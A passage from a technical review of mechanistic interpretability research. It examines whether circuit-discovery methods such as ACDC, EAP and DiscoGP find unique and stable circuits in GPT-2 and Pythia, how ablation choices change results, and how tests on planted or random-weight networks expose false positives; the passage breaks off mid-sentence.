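The paper takes the single removals as evidence that no component is indispensable. The table does show that the full model can do without any one of these edges, but the paper's numbers also show that removing any two breaks the behavior. In the isolated circuit, all three edges are indispensable because cutting any one leaves no path from input to output.

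That last result is strange for a chain. Cutting one edge already blocks the whole path, so if the model still gets 99.8% right, the path isn't necessary, and a second cut should make little difference. The edge into the first MLP block may matter for other reasons, since that block feeds almost every later component, but the other two edges concern only head 10.7. Once the head has lost its direct connection to the output, its input from that MLP block can matter only through the MLP block in the head's layer and the components of the last layer. It is hard to see how losing that input could lower accuracy by 68 percentage points.

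Accuracy may not reflect all of the damage. A single cut could lower the logit difference substantially without changing which name has the higher logit, and a second cut could then push the difference below zero. In that case a third cut should do further harm, but it does almost none. The damaged model also scores below the 50% expected from guessing, so it gives the repeated name the higher logit on most prompts.

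Zero ablation may again be part of the explanation, since it may remove a constant signal that the model relies on, as it did with Yavuz's capital-city neurons. Repeating the removals with average or resampled activations, and reporting logit differences, would help check this. Until someone does, the double removals are weak evidence about how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects.

Chen and colleagues also found that the three edges look essential when one circuit must handle both orders of IOI prompts, but not when each order has its own circuit. In the ABBA order, the right name comes first ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to"), and in the BABA order it comes second ("John and Mary ... John gave a drink to"). With both orders together, removing all three edges from the circuits they had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and DiscoGP could not find any circuit above 80%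 with these edges forbidden. When the researchers searched for a separate circuit for each order, they found sparse ones that worked well without any of the three edges.

But each order on its own is an easier task than the two mixed together. In BABA prompts the answer is always the second name, so a circuit can succeed by position alone, without detecting that a name is repeated. Only the mixed task requires the circuit to distinguish the two orders. The edges may be unnecessary for each order separately because neither requires the computation they perform.

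### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Researchers knew about redundancy in language models before this work, notably from the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of compensation more generally and called it the hydra effect. When an important head or layer is removed, another component makes up for the loss.

Chen and colleagues argue that neither explains their result. In their view, backup heads are largely inactive until something disables the main ones, so backup is an exception that ablation triggers. They say that their circuits, by contrast, are all present and active in the model's normal operation.

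Their experiments don't establish this. To show that circuit B works, they set the other 96% of the edges to zero, a far more drastic intervention than removing a few Name Movers. If some heads become active only when others are missing, we would expect them to become active under this intervention. Every component of a transformer computes something on every prompt, so the fact that a component is "active" in the intact model is not evidence that it contributes to the answer there.

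The removal tests for circuits A and B are more informative. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place. If B were an independent mechanism, the model should still be able to use it, just as head $b$ preserves the behavior when head $a$ is removed, but accuracy falls to 46.2%. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are crucial, or B works only when the rest of the network is removed. DiscoGP's completeness term may encourage the first outcome, because it favors circuits whose removal breaks the behavior, and such a circuit has to include whatever alternative circuits depend on. In either case, GPT-2 does not have two separate mechanisms that can each take over from the other.

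The result differs from ordinary backup because the behavior disappears after the ablation, whereas backup heads preserve it. This is not quite the difference the paper suggests.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether different edges in two circuits indicate different computations, as researchers often assume. They used a copying task in which each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, defined by how often a word occurs in the model's training data. The computation should stay the same across bands because the rule for finding the answer is the same for rare and common words.

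They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each model under five conditions, the four bands plus a control that samples words in proportion to their frequency. Three fresh datasets per condition produced 75 circuits, each of which outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

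| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy kept by edges common to all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% | 14% |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. This could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models process rare and common words differently. But overlap was low even within a band. In the largest model, two runs on new samples from the same band shared well under half of their combined edges.

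To test whether the edges unique to one band are useful only for that band, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and by an average of 73.3 points on the others. Transfer efficiency, the ratio of the second gain to the first, was 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one point. The supposedly specialized edges therefore help almost equally on every band.

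The edges common to all five conditions became less adequate as the models grew. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five worked much better, recovering at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. They form a usable shared core, but they could come from several alternative routes, so their success does not by itself show that there is only one route.

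The core's contents are better evidence. Models are known to copy sequences in two steps. Previous-token heads record at each position which word came before it. Induction heads then use this record to find the earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed. In the larger models, both kinds of heads were more common in the core than outside it. In Pythia-1.4B, the core included all 25 heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the answer word.

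### Edge-level and source-level scoring

The score of the strict core (the edges common to all five conditions) also depends on whether researchers keep only the selected edges (edge-level scoring) or every outgoing edge of the components involved (source-level scoring). For Pythia-1.4B, the strict core scored about 0.12 at the edge level and 0.85 higher at the source level. For Pythia-70M, the gap was 0.22. The same set of edges can therefore look nearly useless or nearly complete depending on the scoring method, which papers may mention only in passing.

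Source-level scoring also conceals non-uniqueness. If two circuits contain the same heads with different connections, this scoring restores many of the missing connections and makes the circuits nearly identical. This may partly explain why earlier work seemed to converge. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, reports a circuit for IOI whose nine heads were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. Nine heads chosen at random from GPT-2's 144 would all fall among those 26 about once in 18 million attempts. This agreement is useful, but it concerns only which heads matter, not how they connect.

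### Could the tests have found a difference?

A failure to find specialized circuits means little if the tests could not have detected them. Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a case in which they knew two mechanisms existed. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that start with one of two cue words. After one cue, the model should copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads above the first layer impaired only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers impaired only the memorized answers, which confirmed that the rules used different components.

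The tests separated the two rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. Their transfer efficiency was about −6%, compared with 81 to 97% between frequency bands.

The control shows that the tests can detect different mechanisms for different inputs, but not that they can detect two mechanisms for the same input, which is what Chen and colleagues claim to have found. If heads $a$ and $b$ could each do the copying for every word, circuits {a} and {b} would both transfer perfectly between bands, and the tests would show no specialization. High transfer would therefore be expected whether the model had one mechanism for all words or two.

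The study could also have missed small effects. The smallest advantage on a circuit's own band that it had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers did find advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points in the experiment with added edges. They attribute these advantages to resampling ablation, because the advantages disappeared when the ablation used zeros. This explanation is not very convincing for the three largest models, because zero ablation reduced their accuracy almost to nothing and left little to compare. When the ablation used average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant either, but transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4B fell to 66%. ACDC also makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so the study could not have detected bands that use the same edge at different positions.

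The main result also held on a second task, in which models chose between "is" and "are" when a nearby noun had the opposite number from the subject. Transfer efficiency was 94 to 99%, and the edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Low-frequency circuits were consistently larger in the copying task (except in the smallest model), but not in this one.

### Many mechanisms, or many descriptions of one

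Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits might differ: the search may be unstable, several subsets of the same computation may each pass the test, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They think their data support the first two reasons but are only consistent with the third. Supporting the third would require removing several circuits in a targeted way.

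The removal data are evidence against the third. If Pythia had a second complete pathway for copying outside a circuit, removing the circuit should have left some accuracy, but it left almost none. Removing circuit A from GPT-2 likewise reduced its accuracy to about chance. Fully separate pathways are therefore unlikely in both cases. It remains possible that pathways diverge in the middle and share a few essential edges. Whether to call those several mechanisms or one mechanism with interchangeable parts is partly a matter of taste.

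For the copying task, the evidence for a single computation is fairly good. It includes the transfer results, the concentration of induction heads in the core, and an experiment on the full models. In that experiment, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into a run on another, using prompts from the same band and from different bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time in both cases. The best layer for this was usually late in the network, where the answer may already be settled, so the experiment is stronger evidence about how the models represent the answer than about how they find it.

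For IOI, the evidence for many mechanisms is weaker than the 4.1% overlap suggests, because all the circuits share 11 edges. But those edges are also poor evidence for one true mechanism. They include the path through head 10.7, and removing the last edge of that path from the full model barely affects its performance. DiscoGP may keep selecting this path because it is an easy way to get the answer when the rest of the network is zeroed out. Both the differences between the circuits and their shared edges could therefore reflect how GPT-2 behaves under zero ablation, and be little evidence of how it works in normal use.

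One could test whether circuits A and B are genuine alternatives by removing from the full model the edges found only in A, the edges found only in B, and both sets together. They would be genuine alternatives if removing either set alone did little harm and removing both did a lot. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers another possible test, a method that estimates whether two models use the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. The method generates variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit, then checks whether the two models' internal representations differ more from each other than from those of their own variants.

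Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers with six hand-written algorithms for one task. The similarity score averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between those and the two counting algorithms. Treating circuits A and B as separate models would extend the method to competing circuits within one network, although zeroing most of the edges could distort the representations for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

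### Prompt families

Some disagreement between circuits might come from treating a mixture of behaviors as a single behavior. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. When a head attends from one token to another, the method looks for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would make that attention weight fall below a threshold. It then repeats the search for the components that sent those signals, working back through the network. This takes one run of the model and no patching.

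They applied it to IOI prompts in both orders and with 15 different wordings, and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups that followed the wording rather than the order. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such groups prompt families.

The two families in GPT-2 use many of the same components. Head 9.9, one of the Name Movers, copies the answer in both, but the signals it receives in each are very different. In the BABA example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends from there to "Kelly". In ABBA prompts, the answer is the first item, so this mechanism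 can't work and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. By their statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that fit better than chance. The signals differ whether or not the descriptions are accurate, so two circuits can contain the same head in the same role and still find the answer differently. This is the reverse of what happened in the copying task.

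So GPT-2 appears to use the positional shortcut that makes BABA prompts easier on their own, which gives some reason to study the two orders separately. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family also works on the other, so it is unclear how much the mechanisms differ. Prompt families also cannot explain most of what Chen and colleagues found, because their 20 IOI circuits all came from the same equal mixture of ABBA and BABA prompts, and each handled nearly all of those prompts.

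## Repeating circuit discovery with changed data and settings

Researchers can test whether circuit discovery meets Hadamard's third condition, stability, by repeating a search with other prompts or settings and comparing the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025, revised May 2026) does this for EAP and its variants.

### From scores to a circuit

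They describe circuit discovery as statistical estimation. The target is an edge's average effect on the output over all the prompts that make up a task. The estimate is its average effect over the prompts the investigator happened to use. If $s_e(x)$ is the effect of edge $e$ on prompt $x$, the target and the estimate are

$$S_e = \mathbb{E}_x[s_e(x)], \qquad \hat{S}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_e(x_i)$$

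A selection rule then turns the estimates into a circuit. The rule in this study takes the 30 edges with the largest estimates, ignoring sign, and adds more edges until the selection contains a path from the model's input to its output.

An edge is either in or out, so a cutoff can magnify a tiny change in the scores. In this invented example, the rule keeps every edge that scores at least 0.50:

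| Edge | Score, first sample | Score, second sample | In first circuit | In second circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.51 | 0.49 | yes | no |
| C | 0.51 | 0.49 | yes | no |
| D | 0.49 | 0.51 | no | yes |
| E | 0.49 | 0.51 | no | yes |
| F | 0.10 | 0.11 | no | no |

No score changes by more than 0.02, but the two circuits share only one of the five edges that appear in either, a Jaccard index of 0.2. If the effects are additive, the circuits are also about equally good, with total effects of 1.92 and 1.91.

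Enough additional prompts would show which edge has the larger average effect, if the true averages differ. Suppose B's true average is 0.505 and D's is 0.495, and each edge's effect varies independently from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of half its mean. It would then take about 5,000 prompts for the gap between B and D to be twice its standard error, or about 20,000 if the standard deviation equals the mean.

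Variation of this size is realistic. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, and found a standard deviation often close to half the mean. For EAP's estimates of the same effects, it often exceeded the mean. Their conclusion that the signal for any one edge is weak compared with the noise is true of a single prompt, but averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error tenfold. An average with an error of 10% is good enough to separate A from F, though not to rank B, C, D and E.

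### New samples, new datasets and paraphrases

The study covered GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

The main test was the bootstrap, which builds a new dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, until the two are the same size. Each new dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. Méloux and colleagues built 100 of these datasets, searched for a circuit with each, and compared every pair of resulting circuits. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and, for two of the tasks, on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index for each test. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different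 predictions.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
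| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.440 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. *Certified Circuits*, which appeared three months before the revision, describes the study as showing that circuits change markedly when the prompts are paraphrased. In the revised tables, paraphrasing changes circuits the least of the three tests. The paraphrase average leaves out the agreement task, but the order is the same on the five combinations that all three tests cover, where the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

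The low bootstrap figure of 0.561 is odd because a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a fresh sample of the same size, so resampling and new datasets should disturb the circuit about equally. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the type of prompt than to sampling noise. But for IOI in the base Llama model, circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and only 0.15 on new datasets, and resampling alone should not quadruple the error. The researchers had two sources of IOI prompts, an existing dataset and a generator. The two tests may have used different prompts or different numbers of them, so 0.561 may reflect more than sampling noise.

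The errors also limit what the Llama results can show about rival circuits. On the agreement task, the Llama circuits fail to match the full model's output on at least three-quarters of the prompts, so they do not reproduce the behavior well enough to count as competing explanations of it.

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is no more informative, because each of those circuits has a single edge. The only edge that can form a path by itself is the direct connection from input to output, and it satisfies the selection rule immediately. This connection may well carry the relevant information, since these prompts end in the noun that the verb must agree with. Yet a variant of EAP-IG returned 21 edges for the same task, not including the direct connection, and had an error of 0.05, compared with 0.06 for the single-edge circuits. Leaving out this combination of model and task lowers the bootstrap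 average to 0.50.

### Splitting the data in larger models

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a similar test on models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models graded text, for instance by rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. For each task, the researchers randomly split the pairs of prompts into halves, scored the edges on each half with a method related to EAP, and compared the 100 highest-scoring edges from each half. The average Jaccard index over ten splits ranged from 0.22 to 0.78 across models and tasks, compared with less than 0.07 for random edges.

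Some of this instability was noise. For Gemma-3-12B rating Yelp reviews, the index was 0.22 with 145 pairs of prompts and 0.47 with 500.

Feldhus and colleagues suspect redundancy as well, at least in Gemma-3-27B. On the grammar task, the circuits found from the two halves of the data had an index of 0.34 for edges but 0.65 for components. They infer that the model has several equivalent pathways through the same components and that each half of the data favors different ones. However, near-ties at the cutoff would produce the same pattern. If a head has ten edges with similar scores, it stays in the circuit whichever of them make the top 100. Removing the edges unique to each half's circuit, separately and together, would help distinguish the two explanations.

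Rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as much as switching to the other half of the data did. Renaming labels within the prompt, such as changing "Premise" to "Statement A", lowered the overlap between circuits by a further 10 to 25 percentage points.

### Changing the settings

In the most striking result from Méloux and colleagues, two versions of EAP-IG with different settings returned circuits with little overlap (a Jaccard index of 0.086) on the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One version summed each edge's scores over the prompts and replaced activations with averages, while the other took the median score and replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts.

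The circuits had 28 and 10 edges, so an index of 0.086 means they shared three. The index could have been at most 0.36, if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

The paper's figures also let us separate the effects of the two changes. A third version summed the scores and used corrupted prompts. It returned 16 edges, and its index with the 28-edge circuit was 0.571, or 16/28, so all 16 edges were in that circuit. Changing the replacement activations therefore only removed edges. The 10-edge circuit can share at most three edges with the 16-edge one, so when only the sum was changed to the median, the index between the two circuits was at most 0.13.

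An investigator should use the sum to find the edges with the largest total effect and the median to find the edges that matter on a typical prompt. An edge that matters a great deal on a third of the prompts and not at all on the rest has a large sum and a median of zero. Since these are different questions, the two circuits are poor evidence that either one lacks a unique answer.

It is also unclear how much these circuits contribute to the model's output. On IOI, the five versions that used corrupted prompts returned circuits of between 3 and 12 edges for the same Llama model, all with an error of 0.69. In the base model, a 7-edge circuit and a 117-edge circuit both had an error of 0.64. One explanation is that these circuits contribute little and the output mostly reflects the corrupted activations outside the circuit.

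Results varied less in a broader comparison in GPT-2 small, which changed several settings at once on Greater-Than and obtained 330 circuits. Only four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, but all 330 together used just 464 of the graph's 32,491 edges. By comparison, 330 random sets of 30 edges would include about 8,500 different edges. The settings strongly influence which edges end up in the circuit, but those edges come from a small part of the graph.

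Changing the discovery method can matter more than changing the data. Feldhus and colleagues compared their usual method with a variant that computes gradients by different rules, and the two methods' top 200 edges had an average index of 0.42. The index between either gradient method and ACDC was only 0.02 to 0.05, though this comparison used just ten pairs of prompts. These values were still several times what chance would produce.

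### The metric and the replacement value

Researchers had already found that localization depends on the details of patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. The first swaps the repeated name for the other name. The second adds random noise to the repeated name's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. The two methods detected different sets of heads.

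They suspected that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the task. On normal prompts, the Name Mover Heads give 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap, these heads correctly attend to the other name in the same way. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' clean activations repaired about half of the logit difference after noise and all of it after a swap.

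Head 11.10, which lowers the right name's logit, stood out clearly when patching effects were measured by logit difference but went undetected when they were measured by probability. In the runs with swapped names, the right name's probability averaged only 0.03. Since probability can't fall below zero, no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average, whereas logit difference has no such limit. The cutoff for detection was a drop of 0.027, and patching head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022.

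Zhang and Nanda also found that patching missed most of the three Name Mover Heads when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name. When they changed the first two names instead, nearly all versions of the method found all three heads. The first experiment traces information about the answer's name or position, and the second traces where the model processes the names themselves.

Even the score of a fixed circuit can change with the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score. Ablating at every token position, rather than only those the circuit specifies, lowered it. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages also lowered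 it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates individual edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

The score also depends on whether the average is taken before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.5, or 80%, while the average of the ratios is (50% + 200%) / 2, or 125%. Miller and colleagues likewise got much higher scores for the IOI circuit when they computed a percentage for each prompt first. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit with a good average score can still match the model poorly on individual prompts.

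Miller and colleagues show the source of one disagreement in a transformer compiled from a short program that reports what proportion of the preceding characters are the letter x. One of the transformer's edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the edge destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge can be left out. In an earlier test, three discovery methods had been scored as wrong for omitting such edges. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

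Both circuits are correct, because each is the answer to a different question about the same network. As Miller and colleagues write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." The disagreement between the circuits is not a sign of instability if a localization claim specifies the ablation. Without that detail, there is no single correct circuit, even in a network whose program is known.

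### The strength of the counterfactual

A counterfactual is the altered input or activation that an investigator compares with the original. Méloux and colleagues varied the counterfactual's strength in GPT-2 small by adding noise to the embeddings of the relevant words at nine amplitudes between 0.01 and 5. The discovered circuits differed across amplitudes, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2.

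Changing the strength of a disturbance can change how components rank by importance, even if every measurement is perfect. Suppose a disturbance of strength $s$ changes the output by $2s$ through one component and by $5s^2$ through another. The first component is more important when $s$ is below 0.4, and the second is more important when $s$ is above 0.4.

Whether such a reversal counts as instability depends on the claim. Some components may matter most when a small amount of noise blurs the name, and others when the name is unrecognizable. A claim about one noise amplitude gives no reason to expect the same circuit at another. But many localization claims don't specify an amplitude, which implies that the result holds over some reasonable range. If the circuit changes within that range, the claim is wrong or needs a qualification.

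If circuit discovery found one circuit at an amplitude of 0.19 and another at 0.21, it would be harder to argue that the two results answer different questions, since nobody has a reason to care about one amplitude rather than the other. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because each amplitude tested was at least twice the previous one.

### Instability and non-identifiability

Méloux and colleagues say that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since limited samples and approximation errors can also cause instability. In the invented table, for example, if the true averages of B and C are slightly above the cutoff and those of D and E slightly below it, exactly one circuit is correct by the selection rule, but small samples will often lead to a different one.

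In GPT-2 small, the bootstrap circuits' Jaccard indices sometimes clustered around several values. This could mean that the search alternates between distinct mechanisms, but clusters can also appear when just two edges have nearly equal scores. If the runs differ only in which of those edges takes the last place in a 20-edge circuit, any two runs either find the same circuit or share 19 of 21 edges, an index of about 0.90.

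Conversely, a search can be stable even when a network has several valid circuits. If heads $a$ and $b$ each suffice for a behavior, a search that always tries removing $a$ first will keep $b$ on every dataset, although $\{a\}$ works just as well. The Jaccard index will be 1 because the order of testing is fixed. GPT-2 small's one-edge agreement circuit may be a real example, since its average Jaccard index is above 0.8, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose for calling a circuit stable.

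Larger samples do not solve this problem. As the number of prompts grows, the estimated scores approach their true averages. Unless some scores are exactly tied at the cutoff, a fixed procedure will therefore almost always return the same circuit, even if other circuits would also work. A bootstrap test measures how close the procedure is to that point. Even the method proposed in *Certified Circuits*, which guarantees stability under changes to the dataset, does not show that its circuit is the only one that works.

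Evidence of non-identifiability requires different circuits that each reproduce the behavior under the same metric and ablation. The closest case in the tables of Méloux and colleagues is IOI in GPT-2 small, where one version of EAP-IG returned 5 edges and another returned 20. The two circuits share one edge and have errors of 0.10 and 0.11. Both may be adequate, but circuits of 12 and 19 edges had the same errors, so, as with the Llama circuits, the selected edges may not produce the score. Scoring an empty circuit, with every edge corrupted, would help distinguish the two explanations.

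## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known or absent

When two searches of a language model return different circuits, researchers have no known correct circuit to compare them with. They therefore also test their methods on networks where they know the answer. Some of these networks contain a mechanism that researchers built in, which a good method should find. Others have random weights and have learned nothing, so a good method should not report a learned mechanism.

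### Planting a circuit

In a transformer compiled with Tracr, the programmer knows which heads and MLP blocks carry out each step of the program. But as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, these networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method could do well just by finding the nonzero parts.

Gupta and colleagues built 86 more realistic networks by training transformers to imitate a known circuit. In 85 cases this was a Tracr program, and in the other it was a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They first assigned each component of the known circuit to a place in the new network. Training then combined three penalties:

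1. a penalty for wrong answers on ordinary inputs;
2. a penalty if copying an assigned component's activation from one input to another changes the output differently from the same swap in the original program;
3. a penalty if copying an unassigned component's activation in this way changes the answer at all.

The third penalty is new in this work. Without it, components outside the planned circuit did part of the computation. The 16 networks in the main evaluation met the second and third requirements on every validation example.

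Gupta and colleagues then tested five discovery methods on these 16 networks. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge inside the planted circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them, and plain EAP did much worse. But EAP relies on slopes, which were very small in these networks, possibly because training had continued until the swaps worked perfectly. Its poor result may therefore not carry over to ordinary models.

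### Whether the planted circuit is the only one

The training makes a network respond to swaps as the program would. It doesn't rule out other sets of components that can reproduce the output, and the appendices of *InterpBench* give some reasons to think such sets might exist.

One program returns its input. Its planted circuit includes a component whose activation can be swapped with essentially no effect, so a circuit without that component is just as faithful under the same ablation. Omitting the component would still count as a mistake on the benchmark.

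The planted circuits also do surprisingly badly on the usual test of faithfulness. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations (mean ablation), accuracy stayed above 90% in only seven of the 16 networks. It fell to zero in a network that reports the proportion of x's so far, partly because a numerical output counted as wrong if it moved by 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy in that network was 84%. But the numerical tolerance doesn't apply to the 14 networks that choose between categories, and accuracy among those was as low as 63%. A search that rewards faithfulness under mean ablation may well return something other than the planted circuit.

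Zero ablation gave even stranger results. In a network that compares the numbers of open and close brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

The third penalty swaps one unassigned component at a time, so it would miss two unassigned components that back each other up. To discourage such backups, the researchers swapped a random half of the unassigned components together in the 69 networks added after the main evaluation.

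Finally, the training determines which attention heads belong to the planted circuit, but not which parts of those heads. A head can do its job through what it attends to, what it copies, or both, so Gupta and colleagues did not distinguish between these in the scoring. The planted circuit is therefore a correct description of the network at one level of detail and under one kind of intervention. A method that fails to return it may have made an error or found another circuit that works.

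### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 locations don't respond, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will still flag about 50 of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations for each sentence, and looked for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual 5% significance threshold. A correction for multiple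 tests would remove them, as it would have removed the original salmon result.

The correction doesn't help when a random network really does contain the information. To show this, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. They compared probes on trained models with probes on 100 random versions of each model:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{101}$$

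In trained BERT, probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random networks only in the middle layers. A random layer scrambles a word's vector without erasing it, so a probe can still detect words such as "awful". Someone who compared the probe only with guessing might conclude that a layer computes sentiment when it only passes the words along.

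The result was more encouraging for geography. Probes on the word embeddings of Pythia-160M alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of places. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than probes on the random ones. So the model seems to learn something about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

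### Features in random transformers

In some circuits, the components are learned features, which researchers often find with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. To check whether a feature is meaningful, researchers ask a language model to describe what activates it, then test whether the description predicts where it is active.

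In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models had description scores similar to those of features from the trained models, especially in the larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

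These features really are present in the random network, and if a feature is active on one particular word, a description that says so is correct. But that doesn't show that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activate a feature. In trained models, features in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens, whereas in random models they mostly continued to activate on only one or a few. They therefore conclude only that a high average description score is not enough to show that SAEs find something of value in trained models, and they don't rule out that SAEs do.

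### Aligning an algorithm with a random network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions don't automatically avoid this problem, even though they test what a network uses and not just what it contains.

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. For IOI, the algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. An alignment map is an invertible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, a few of which represent this variable. The experimenter replaces those coordinates with their values from another prompt, translates back, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

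Researchers normally restrict the map to linear functions, in effect rotations of the activation space. Sutter and colleagues also allowed nonlinear maps, using neural networks with up to eight or ten layers. With these they got perfect scores for IOI in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task.

They also prove a general result. Suppose that

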